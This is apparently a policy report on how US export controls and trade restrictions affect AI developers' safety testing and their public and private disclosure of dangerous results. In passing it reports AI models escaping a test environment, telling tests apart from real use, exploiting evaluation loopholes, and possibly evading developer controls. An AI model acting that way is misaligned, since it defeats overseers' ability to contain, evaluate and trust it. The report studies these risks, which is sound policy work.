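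Bloomfield and colleagues propose two more detailed measures. First, the departments would issue guidance explaining which licences testers should use, promise to answer applications by a fixed deadline, and confirm that genuine evaluations do not count as helping to make weapons. Second, they would create safe harbours through an exception in the Commerce rules and a matching exemption in the State rules, so that approved organisations could test with foreign specialists without applying for a licence each time. To prevent abuse, the departments could limit the safe harbours to people from low-risk countries, require staff screening and record-keeping, and audit the organisations periodically.

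Most of the benefit would come from the State exemption, since the Commerce rules already allow most transfers to allies. The Canadian and British institutes could see the modified-pathogen results without a separate application. The South African institute might gain nothing, depending on which countries the departments considered low-risk. The conditions are worth having even if they slow some companies down, because a broad exemption for "safety work" would also cover people sharing the instructions that the rules are meant to keep from spreading.

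Neither department appears to have since published guidance or an exception for AI safety testers. The State Department's December 2025 rule addressed trade with allies in general and excluded biological agents from the exemption. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes guidance about chips. Either department could still have given a company a licence or an answer in private.

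BIS has relaxed these controls before when it had evidence that they achieved little. Until December 2023, it required licences to send listed pathogens and the related technology even to Australia Group members. It approved about 1,000 such applications in 2021 and refused none, according to its *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023). BIS then dropped the requirement for everything except the two toxins.

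### Export law as a reason to test

Bloomfield and colleagues also see a benefit in the rules. If a public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, the law may treat the developer as having exported it. A developer that takes this possibility seriously has a reason to find out before release what its model will reveal.

Just Security goes further, arguing that the developer is probably the exporter because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards it has. Civil liability for export violations is strict, meaning that the government does not have to prove intent, so a developer could still be liable even if a user had tricked the model with a jailbreak. Neither article cites a case in which an agency penalised a developer for a model's answer, so it is hard to say how much this risk influences companies.

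Avoiding tests would not necessarily protect a developer either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that under separate Commerce controls on exports for weapons programmes, an exporter that deliberately avoids learning how a product will be used can count as having known. The threat of liability gives a developer a reason to test, but not to bring in the best foreign experts. A company could test thoroughly with an all-American team, which would be legally safer but might miss more problems.

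### What the law forbids and what uncertainty discourages

Export law requires authorisation for particular transfers, mainly of technical data controlled by the State Department to any foreign person, and of unpublished production methods for listed pathogens to people from outside the Australia Group. It does not ban biological testing or foreign participation in it. A developer can often comply by giving foreign staff only the parts of a file that they may see. Universities and defence companies already do this under technology control plans, which set out who may see what and require access logs and regular audits.

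Uncertainty about the rules could discourage testers from sharing many results that the law allows them to share. An expert can take hours to decide whether one answer is controlled, and a single evaluation may produce thousands of answers. It is also unclear how the rules apply to a protocol that looks plausible but would not work, and testers often cannot tell whether a protocol would work without a laboratory.

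American testers may also be unsure whether their work is legal, even when no foreigner is involved. The Commerce rules forbid Americans to provide services that they know "may assist or benefit" the design or production of biological weapons. A tester who prompts a model to describe such a weapon might worry about breaking this rule. Bloomfield and colleagues think that good-faith testing should not count as a violation, but they want BIS to say so because the possible penalties include prison.

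Nobody has publicly identified a test that export law delayed or narrowed. Bloomfield and colleagues show convincingly that companies have an incentive to exclude foreign experts or test less, but their examples of affected testers are hypothetical. Their best evidence of a practical problem is OpenAI's request, which gives no examples. OpenAI also had a general interest in lighter regulation, and most of its submission is about energy, manufacturing and other rules it wanted changed.

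A second submission to the White House on the same day is slight evidence that the problem is not widely felt. *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025), written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes obstacles to the safe development of biological AI. It discusses legal liability, the cost of tests for smaller companies and CAISI's limited capacity to evaluate many models, but not export controls. However, the center is not an AI developer and may not have encountered the licensing problem.

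Developers keep working with foreign testers, including the British institute. They may have licences, share only what the rules allow, or have decided that the rules do not apply. A company that had risked breaking the rules would have little reason to say so, but one that had waited for a licence or excluded a foreign expert could report it without admitting to a violation. The lack of such reports suggests that serious delays are uncommon, although companies rarely disclose how they staff their most sensitive tests.

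## Do developers disclose less when results can be used against them?

Since the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, American developers have published some of their most alarming results on hacking, even though in theory a developer should publish less once a bad result can bring a penalty larger than the benefit of being open. But they also report more to officials in private, and they have withheld details that outsiders would need to check their claims.

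### Why silence usually looks bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers might reveal the quality of their products even if no law required it, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose five companies have safety scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Buyers cannot see the scores, but they can verify any score that a company publishes. If every company stays silent, buyers assume the average, which is 6, so the companies with 10 and 8 gain by publishing. Buyers then assume that each silent company has a score of 4, the average of the remaining three, so the company with 6 publishes too. The last two average 3, so the company with 4 publishes. Only the company with 2 stays silent, and buyers can infer its score.

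Two of the argument's assumptions fail for dangerous abilities: that publishing a result has little downside, and that everyone who reads it wants the same thing from it. If a model can write working exploits, a security company has a reason to choose it, but an official has a reason to restrict foreign access to it.

Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the company has a result to publish. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop if buyers don't know this, because a silent company may have nothing to report. An AI developer can ensure it has nothing to report by not running the test.

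### How a penalty changes the choice

Let *V* be the value of publishing a result, *F* the expected fine for staying silent, and *R* the cost of a trade restriction. Let *d* be the amount that publishing adds to the probability of a restriction. The developer gains by publishing if:

**V + F > R × d**

Suppose publishing is worth 5 to a developer, a restriction would cost it 200, and there is no fine for staying silent. The developer publishes only if *d*, the increase in the chance of a restriction from publishing, is below 5 ÷ 200, or 2.5 percentage points. If silence always brings a fine of 10, the limit rises to 15 ÷ 200, or 7.5 points. If regulators catch only one silent company in five, the expected fine is 2 and the limit is 3.5 points.

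When a developer decides whether to publish results, the risk of restriction matters only to the extent that publishing increases it. A developer that already faces a 30% chance of restriction should still publish if doing so raises the chance only to 31%.

These values are invented, but a restriction probably hurts a leading developer far more than one candid report helps it. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* explains that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide use of their best models. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank said that businesses "can't rely on something that could be switched off". Martin Chorzempa, a researcher at the Peterson Institute, expected customers to worry about future models from OpenAI and Google as well. The harm can therefore outlast the restriction and spread to companies that were not restricted.

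California's fines, at most $1 million per violation of SB 53, are small compared with the revenue a company could lose to a restriction. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives $500 million in annual revenue as the law's threshold for large developers. A company at that threshold takes in about $25 million in 18 days, which is how long the controls on Fable lasted. If a restriction cost it all of that revenue, a certain $1 million fine for not disclosing would raise the added risk of restriction it would accept from disclosing by 4 percentage points (1 ÷ 25). A company with a hundred times the revenue that lost a tenth of it for 18 days would lose about $250 million, and the same fine would raise the added risk it would accept by only 0.4 points.

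### What developers must publish

Under SB 53, developers publish some information and send the rest to the state. They must publish a transparency report before releasing or modifying a frontier model, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains. Large developers must include the results of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as an outcome with more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that reports of major incidents and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally go privately to government agencies.

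The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on private reporting. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories send a full report on each model to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce serious risks.

| | Public | Regulator only | What the developer may hold back from the public |
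|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, and a report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed | Full framework and model report, and serious incidents | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

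A developer in California must describe what it redacted and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law firm ZwillGen warns companies that excessive redaction could undercut their disclosures, and that misleading statements may now bring civil liability. But "national security" is a broad reason for redaction, and it covers the results most likely to interest an export official. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American state bills and international rules repeatedly require developers to disclose a safety protocol, often in redacted form.

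Developers also influence when a report is due. According to Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025), each company's framework must define which modifications are large enough to require a new report, so a developer that wanted to disclose less could set a high threshold.

Deadlines for reporting incidents are tighter. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that California allows 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. It also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which reduces the risk of telling the regulator,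 but it cannot stop an export official in another country from using the report against the company.

California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. In the model, the expected fine for silence is therefore well below the maximum.

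*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by a large group of researchers for the Carnegie Endowment, reviews California's SB 53 a year after it passed. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify what they say. The report calls this a critical first step, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But it concludes that California still needs to strengthen the outside bodies that evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

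Anthropic supported SB 53, which requires developers to disclose safety information, according to the California State Assembly. A company that already publishes a lot can benefit from a law that makes its competitors do the same, because its own reports then stand out less as evidence of danger.

### Model reports before and after June 2026

Developers were publishing more about safety before the controls. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It also notes that multiple developers activated safeguards that year as a precaution, because their models might help novices make biological weapons.

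Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of what developers' model reports contained before and after June 2026. The main public statements allow only a rough comparison.

| Hazard | Before the controls | After the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic published trial scores for Opus 4, and found that the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had crossed its threshold for known weapons | OpenAI published evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, but no CBRN rating under its newer legal framework |
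| Cyberattack | Anthropic described Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws and chain them into attacks | OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, then that Astra had it, but gave no cyber rating under its legal framework |
| AI research | Anthropic gave Congress the speed-up that Opus 4 achieved in training another model | Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet part of its threshold, and let METR investigate, but redacted much of the best evidence |

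The clearest gap is at OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires. The framework commits OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four hazards: cyberattack, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI assigned no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

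The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026. OpenAI says it is confident it complied. It published evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no assessment for loss of control, the hazard its models had just demonstrated in July by escaping a test environment.

Fear of export controls does not explain this gap well. OpenAI had never published these ratings before, so it was not abandoning an earlier practice. It also omitted the ratings for all four hazards, whereas the June controls were about hacking. OpenAI gave Astra the highest hacking rating in its older framework, which a company trying to hide results from export officials would have withheld first.

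OpenAI's candour about Astra is the strongest evidence that developers have not started disclosing less. The company gave its first warning almost four weeks before release, when it could have waited until it had finished the tests. There is some evidence for Anthropic too. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rated the company's transparency as industry-leading and its tests of autonomous AI research as solid. The institute also found that the major developers had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits.

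Those legal deadlines make it hard to isolate the effect of the controls. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, five months before the government restricted Anthropic's models. If the law led developers to publish more and the controls led them to publish less, the amount they published could stay the same.

Comparing what developers say about different hazards does not isolate the effect of the controls. The controls were about hacking, so fear of them should reduce what developers say about hacking more than what they say about biological weapons. But the models also became much better at hacking in those months, which gave developers more to report. Anthropic's share sale gave it another reason to be candid.

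Some reports may also become less informative for technical reasons. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer that distrusts its results has good reason to publish fewer of them or hedge more. Comparing published reports also can't reveal tests that a developer decided not to run.

### Telling officials first

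The government now learns about many models before the public does, through the voluntary process in President Trump's June executive order and Anthropic's promises in the June settlement.

Early access can make publishing less risky for the developer, because officials may find an alarming result in their own tests anyway. Suppose such a result raises the chance of a restriction by 10 percentage points once officials know about it, and the developer will publish only if doing so adds no more than 2.5 points. If officials would learn of the result only from a public report, publishing adds the full 10 points, and the developer withholds it. If officials have an 80% chance of finding it themselves, publishing adds only 10 × 0.2 = 2 points, and the developer publishes.

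This assumes that officials react the same way to private and public results. They may be more likely to act on public ones, because members of Congress, competitors and journalists can ask why they have not. A developer might share a result privately so that officials face less pressure to act.

Developers also have to decide whether to give officials access in the first place, and refusing might lead to export controls. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told The Information in October that such controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that Michael pointed to past limits on exporting encryption and on foreigners' use of a technology. Michael also repeated the disputed claim that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model, and said that the company was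 under export controls within two hours.

Michael is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, where he oversees the government's relationship with developers and how they report incidents. A company reporting an incident must therefore go through an official who has publicly endorsed export controls as a form of discipline.

Michael's threat was aimed at companies that do not cooperate, so in effect it penalizes withholding information from the government. It could lead developers to tell officials more, but it gives them no reason to tell the public more. Michael also questioned companies that ask the government to stop them because they could do something dangerous, and described this as a way to keep rivals from getting there first. An official who takes that view may treat a public warning as a commercial tactic, which gives developers a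 reason to say less publicly.

None of this proves that the threat has led any developer to disclose less. Michael spoke after OpenAI had reported on Astra, and in the following weeks Anthropic still made its disclosure to investors and let in METR's investigators.

### The cryptography findings

In the most prominent case of withheld results, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

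They did publish what most users need to know. The weaknesses do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, and both plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

Even without export controls, the companies would have had a security reason to withhold the methods, because anyone who could reproduce the attack might use it against systems that have not yet switched. Security researchers routinely tell the affected organisations first and publish later. Anthropic is also not keeping the whole subject secret, since it recently published other cryptographic research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new standards.

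Withholding the dates is harder to justify on those grounds. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but without dates outsiders can't check how long they or the government waited. Publishing the dates might help an adversary judge how fast American models are improving, but it might also embarrass the companies or the government.

Officials influenced the public account too. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the government, OpenAI and Anthropic coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. Earlier that week, the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies announced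 no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The companies did not mention export controls, and the danger of publishing an attack is enough to explain most of their secrecy. But the case shows that when a developer finds a test result, it and government officials can now agree on what to announce before the public hears of it. That government had restricted one of these companies six months earlier, so outsiders cannot tell whether that company would have said more if it had been free to choose.

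### What Chinese developers publish

Anthropic's 2028 paper reports that 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published safety tests and that none had published CBRN results. Its text does not name the study behind this count, list the 13 companies or define a safety test. A plausible source is the annual survey of Chinese AI safety by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, but this is unconfirmed.

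The answer depends on who counts as a developer. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published results from tests of frontier risks in July 2025, along with a framework it wrote with Concordia AI. A count of only commercial developers would exclude it. AI Frontiers also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul summit's safety commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy worldwide.

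According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without publishing the results. Chinese law requires companies to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launch. The assessments deal mainly with content, such as whether answers conform to "core socialist values", so a company can pass without saying anything about weapons.

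Chinese testers sometimes publish risks without identifying the models that pose them. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, examined fifteen models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team for the risks of AI-written code, and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without training could get complete attack code, which resembles the novice thresholds in American safety frameworks. CAICT anonymised most of its results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Anonymity may persuade companies to take part, but it also removes the pressure that drives unravelling, because buyers cannot tell which company to avoid. In February 2026 CAICT extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

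No updated version of the 3-in-13 count appears to exist, but Chinese companies have said more about hacking since Anthropic cited it. In August 2026 Zhipu announced that its GLM-5.3 model had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and reproducing software flaws. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) reports that Zhipu compared this with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 also scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for the previous version. Zhipu said that it and more than ten security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them medium or high severity, and were reporting them to China's national databases.

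Two months after the United States restricted Mythos 5 over its hacking ability, Zhipu was advertising that its own model was slightly better on one test. The company may have valued publicity highly and had little to lose by publishing, since BIS had already put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

In October, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Reducing the ability itself makes sense for such a model because users can remove a separate filter. The announcement came eight days after China proposed export restrictions on the use of AI to help find software flaws, so a Chinese company now has a reason to play down this ability at home as well as abroad. However, fear of AI-powered cyberattacks was also growing, which is enough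 to explain the change.

There is no sign that any Chinese company has published test results on biological or chemical weapons risks since Anthropic's paper. Outsiders are providing some of the missing information. In August, AI Safety in China announced that the risk indices on Concordia AI's monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

### Do they face a double bind?

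A Chinese developer gives American officials a reason to restrict it if it publishes an alarming result, but it looks careless if it publishes nothing. Anthropic, for example, cited the lack of published CBRN results from Chinese developers in its case for chip controls.

The evidence about published hazard results is less direct, because no prominent American argument for restrictions appears to rest on a hazard test that a Chinese developer ran and published itself. Jack Clark's testimony and CAISI's figures came from American tests of DeepSeek's models. But *Red Lines* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to US national security, partly because of the formidable abilities of systems from at least seven developers. Those abilities include coding and acting as agents, which companies advertise to customers.

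American testers can do this because Chinese developers publish so many of their models' weights. If outsiders are going to test a model anyway, publishing its developer's own test results adds almost nothing to the risk of a restriction, and even a small benefit is enough to justify it. Fear of American restrictions is therefore a weak explanation for the missing results. A likelier explanation is that Chinese companies gain little from publishing them, because their regulators ask about content and their customers ask about price and performance.

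A complete double bind, in which a company faces the same risk of restriction whether or not it publishes, would discourage testing but not publication. Suppose the risk is 30% either way, a restriction would cost the company 200, and publishing a test result is worth 5. A company that already has a result should publish it, because it gains 5 and its risk stays the same. But if the test costs 6, a company that runs it and publishes the result loses 1. If a reassuring result cut the risk by 10 percentage points, it would be worth a further 200 × 0.1 = 20, and the test would be well worth running.

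Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, is a useful case because its test result was reassuring. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported on 24 July that a British and American study had scored the model at 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. Four days later, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) described an argument in Silicon Valley over whether to ban Chinese open models, amid concern in Washington about how fast Chinese AI was advancing and spreading. The low score may have calmed some people, and the United States might have acted faster without it. But a Chinese developer deciding whether to pay for its own hazard tests could reasonably doubt that a good result would help.

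## What rules could keep safety reporting and trade restrictions apart?

No rule written for AI appears to stop US trade officials from using a developer's own safety report as grounds for an export control. Several proposals would limit the harm by keeping officials from inferring too much from one test, keeping developers from distorting their thresholds, or making it less risky to publish bad results. A rule that fixes one of these problems can make another worse.

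### A hazard scale set by government

Developers write their own capability thresholds, so they can adjust them to suit themselves. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an anonymous policy document from November, would have the federal government set the thresholds instead. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards each level requires. They would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would then test whether each model's safeguards match its level.

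The proposal is modelled on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which an inspector can measure. A biosafety level depends more on expert judgement about a pathogen and the work a laboratory does with it. AI hazard levels would be closer to biosafety levels, which Anthropic also used as the model for its AI Safety Levels in 2023.

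If governments wrote the thresholds, words such as "severe" would therefore still require judgement, but the people making it would not be selling the model. Every developer would also use the same scale. At present, OpenAI can rate a model Critical for hacking, while Anthropic's framework has no cyber threshold. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) describes a common industry scale, but it rates jailbreaks rather than models.

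An official scale could also make trade restrictions easier to impose. The proposal does not mention export controls, so nothing in it would stop BIS from requiring a licence for every model above a certain level. Developers who could no longer skew that safety threshold themselves would lobby over it instead. The agencies might skew it too, since some have their own interest in keeping technology from rivals.

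Congress could reduce this risk by requiring a separate finding before any hazard level led to an export control. The Export Control Reform Act already has a similar requirement for emerging technologies. When the government identifies one to control, it must consider three things that a hazard level doesn't measure: how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect American research, and whether the controls would work.

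### Government tests before release

President Trump's June 2026 executive order relies on officials testing models that developers volunteer before release. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. Tucker reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, even though many of its details are confidential.

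Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Tests at CAISI would mainly help officials judge whether a result justifies a restriction. In June officials acted within about a day on a report from Amazon, which sells its own AI models. With their own tests, they could have checked the claim and run the same prompts on rival models. Testing every leading model would also make publication less risky for developers.

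The secrecy undermines much of this, because developers cannot tell in advance which result will bring a restriction and outsiders cannot check that officials apply the same standard to every company. Officials have good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train models to pass them and some questions would help an attacker. But the White House could do what examiners routinely do and publish a syllabus and a pass mark without the questions. For example, it could state which kinds of attack it tests and how much better than existing tools a model must be before officials intervene.

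CAISI is also poorly placed to reassure developers, because it and BIS both answer to the commerce secretary, who signed the June letter. A company that volunteers a model for testing gives evidence to the department that can restrict it. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee also favours federal testing. A larger testing role would make CAISI's connection to BIS more important.

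### Three bills to decide who can block a model

A president can withdraw an executive order at any time, but a statute could set lasting rules on who may block a model and on what evidence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

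| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Whose tests count | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan, revised version) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | The regulator, through licensing | Independent verification organisations | Developer needs approval before release |
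| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft by Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce secretary can block release and issue emergency halting orders |

These bills would help to separate safety from trade, though that is not their main aim. In June, Lutnick wanted to stop a model he considered dangerous and turned to a law about foreigners. If officials had a domestic power to pause a model, they would not have to describe a safety problem as an export issue. Using that power would also take the model away from Americans, and the risk of political backlash would discourage officials from acting on weak cases.

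The SAFE AI Act is the only one that directly addresses AI research. Under the act, CAISI could require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what they put into development, and to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such a rule would target the danger in American laboratories, which chip controls on China don't affect. But most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and the leading models may be very different by then.

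The July version of FRONTIER defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later substantial modifications, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Unless the revised bill changed that definition, it would miss some very capable models trained with fewer operations, as California's SB 53 does.

FRONTIER also lacks the binding standards that many campaigners want. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations asked that the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory standards.

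Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill with a much more specific threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessments. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

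That threshold would limit political misuse, but it is less exact than it looks. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, twice the limit, but there is a 99% chance that nobody dies. Lawyers could argue for years over whether that is an "imminent" risk of killing more than 50. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because two of its models were restricted in June on evidence that would probably have failed this test.

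None of these proposals seems to address what happens to the evidence afterwards. Hashim and colleagues don't mention any limit in the three congressional bills on what the new regulator could share with BIS, which is also part of the Commerce Department.

### Steps between inaction and shutdown

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames June's abrupt shutdown on the lack of any trusted way to evaluate a security claim and choose a proportionate remedy. Rasser proposes a statutory agency to review the security of AI models, with emergency powers designed for the purpose, secure funding and protection against industry capture. Some critics think companies would capture such an agency anyway. Rasser replies that companies already have more influence without one, because an unvalidated corporate claim decided the outcome in June.

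Two intermediate measures have already been tried. Anthropic built a classifier in June, which officials could have required while leaving Fable online. Officials also had Anthropic and then OpenAI temporarily limit a model to vetted users.

The earlier rule shows why the choice of measures matters. Under that rule, a measure is worthwhile if the probability of danger *p* exceeds C ÷ (C + L). The values are again invented.

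| Measure | Cost if needless (C) | Harm averted (L) | Better than nothing above | Best of the three when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a fix, leave the model online | 0.5 | 8 | 6% | 6–33% |
| Limit access to vetted users | 4 | 15 | 21% | 33–55% |
| Shut the model down | 10 | 20 | 33% | Above 55% |

An official whose only option is a shutdown should order one once p passes 33%. With all three options, the official should act once p passes 6%, but shut the model down only above 55%. Graduated measures therefore lower the evidence needed to act and raise the evidence needed for a shutdown.

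They also reduce the loss a developer can expect from disclosure. The developer in the earlier example feared a restriction that would mean a loss of 200, so it could accept only 2.5 percentage points of added risk from publishing. If the likely response were limited access, with a loss of 40, it could accept up to 12.5 points.

Officials who would hesitate to shut down a model might order fixes every week, though, and each fix could block more legitimate work, as Anthropic's new classifier did. Expiry dates on these orders would help. World Trade Organization rules on food safety let a country restrict imports provisionally when scientific evidence is insufficient, but the country must seek better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. A similar rule for models might let an emergency order last two weeks, after which officials would have to produce test results to renew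 it.

Graduated measures don't work once a developer has published a model's weights. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill under which developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Developers can do this on their own servers but not on other people's computers, so any decision to restrict a model with published weights has to be made before release.

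### What aviation protects

American aviation has the best-known system for persuading people to report their own mistakes. On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

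The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Aviation staff were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports. Today's Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report.
2. NASA's analysts may call the person for details. They then remove identifying information and return proof that the person filed a report.
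3. NASA warns the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards and adds anonymised reports to a public database.
4. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of the violation from another source, it may still record it, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person reported within ten days and meets certain other conditions.

The conditions exclude deliberate violations, accidents, crimes and conduct that suggests a pilot is not competent to fly. They also exclude anyone whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Under a separate programme for airlines, the FAA generally forgoes a fine if an airline discloses its own inadvertent violation before the agency finds out, stops it at once and agrees to a lasting fix.

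An AI version could protect developers that promptly report a dangerous test result, and employees who report one that their company has hidden. It would address lost disclosure more directly than any of the other proposals. A safe harbour for foreign testers, by contrast, would protect the sharing of results during a test, not the company that reports them. But AI differs from aviation in ways that matter:

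| | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Many thousands of individuals | A handful of companies and their staff |
| Can the recipient hide the source? | Usually | Rarely, because few companies have such capable models |
| Who receives the report | NASA, which cannot punish pilots | Often CAISI, in the same department as BIS |
| What a competitor can do with it | Avoid the same hazard | Copy the method, or lobby for a restriction |

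The larger problem is that aviation's rule protects people who report hazards from punishment but doesn't stop regulators from acting on those hazards. A pilot's report doesn't prevent the FAA from grounding an unsafe aircraft, as it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. A licence requirement on a dangerous model is more like a grounding than a fine, so a copy of the aviation rule would have protected Anthropic from a penalty for admitting that Fable had a flaw, but Lutnick could still have restricted the model.

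Immunity also applies only in the country that grants it. If a Chinese developer reported a dangerous ability to its own government, China's promise not to punish the company would not bind BIS. Countries agree on aviation safety partly because none of them gains from another's near misses. With AI, a rival's military may want to know about the same ability that alarms a safety tester.

### Should they be separate at all?

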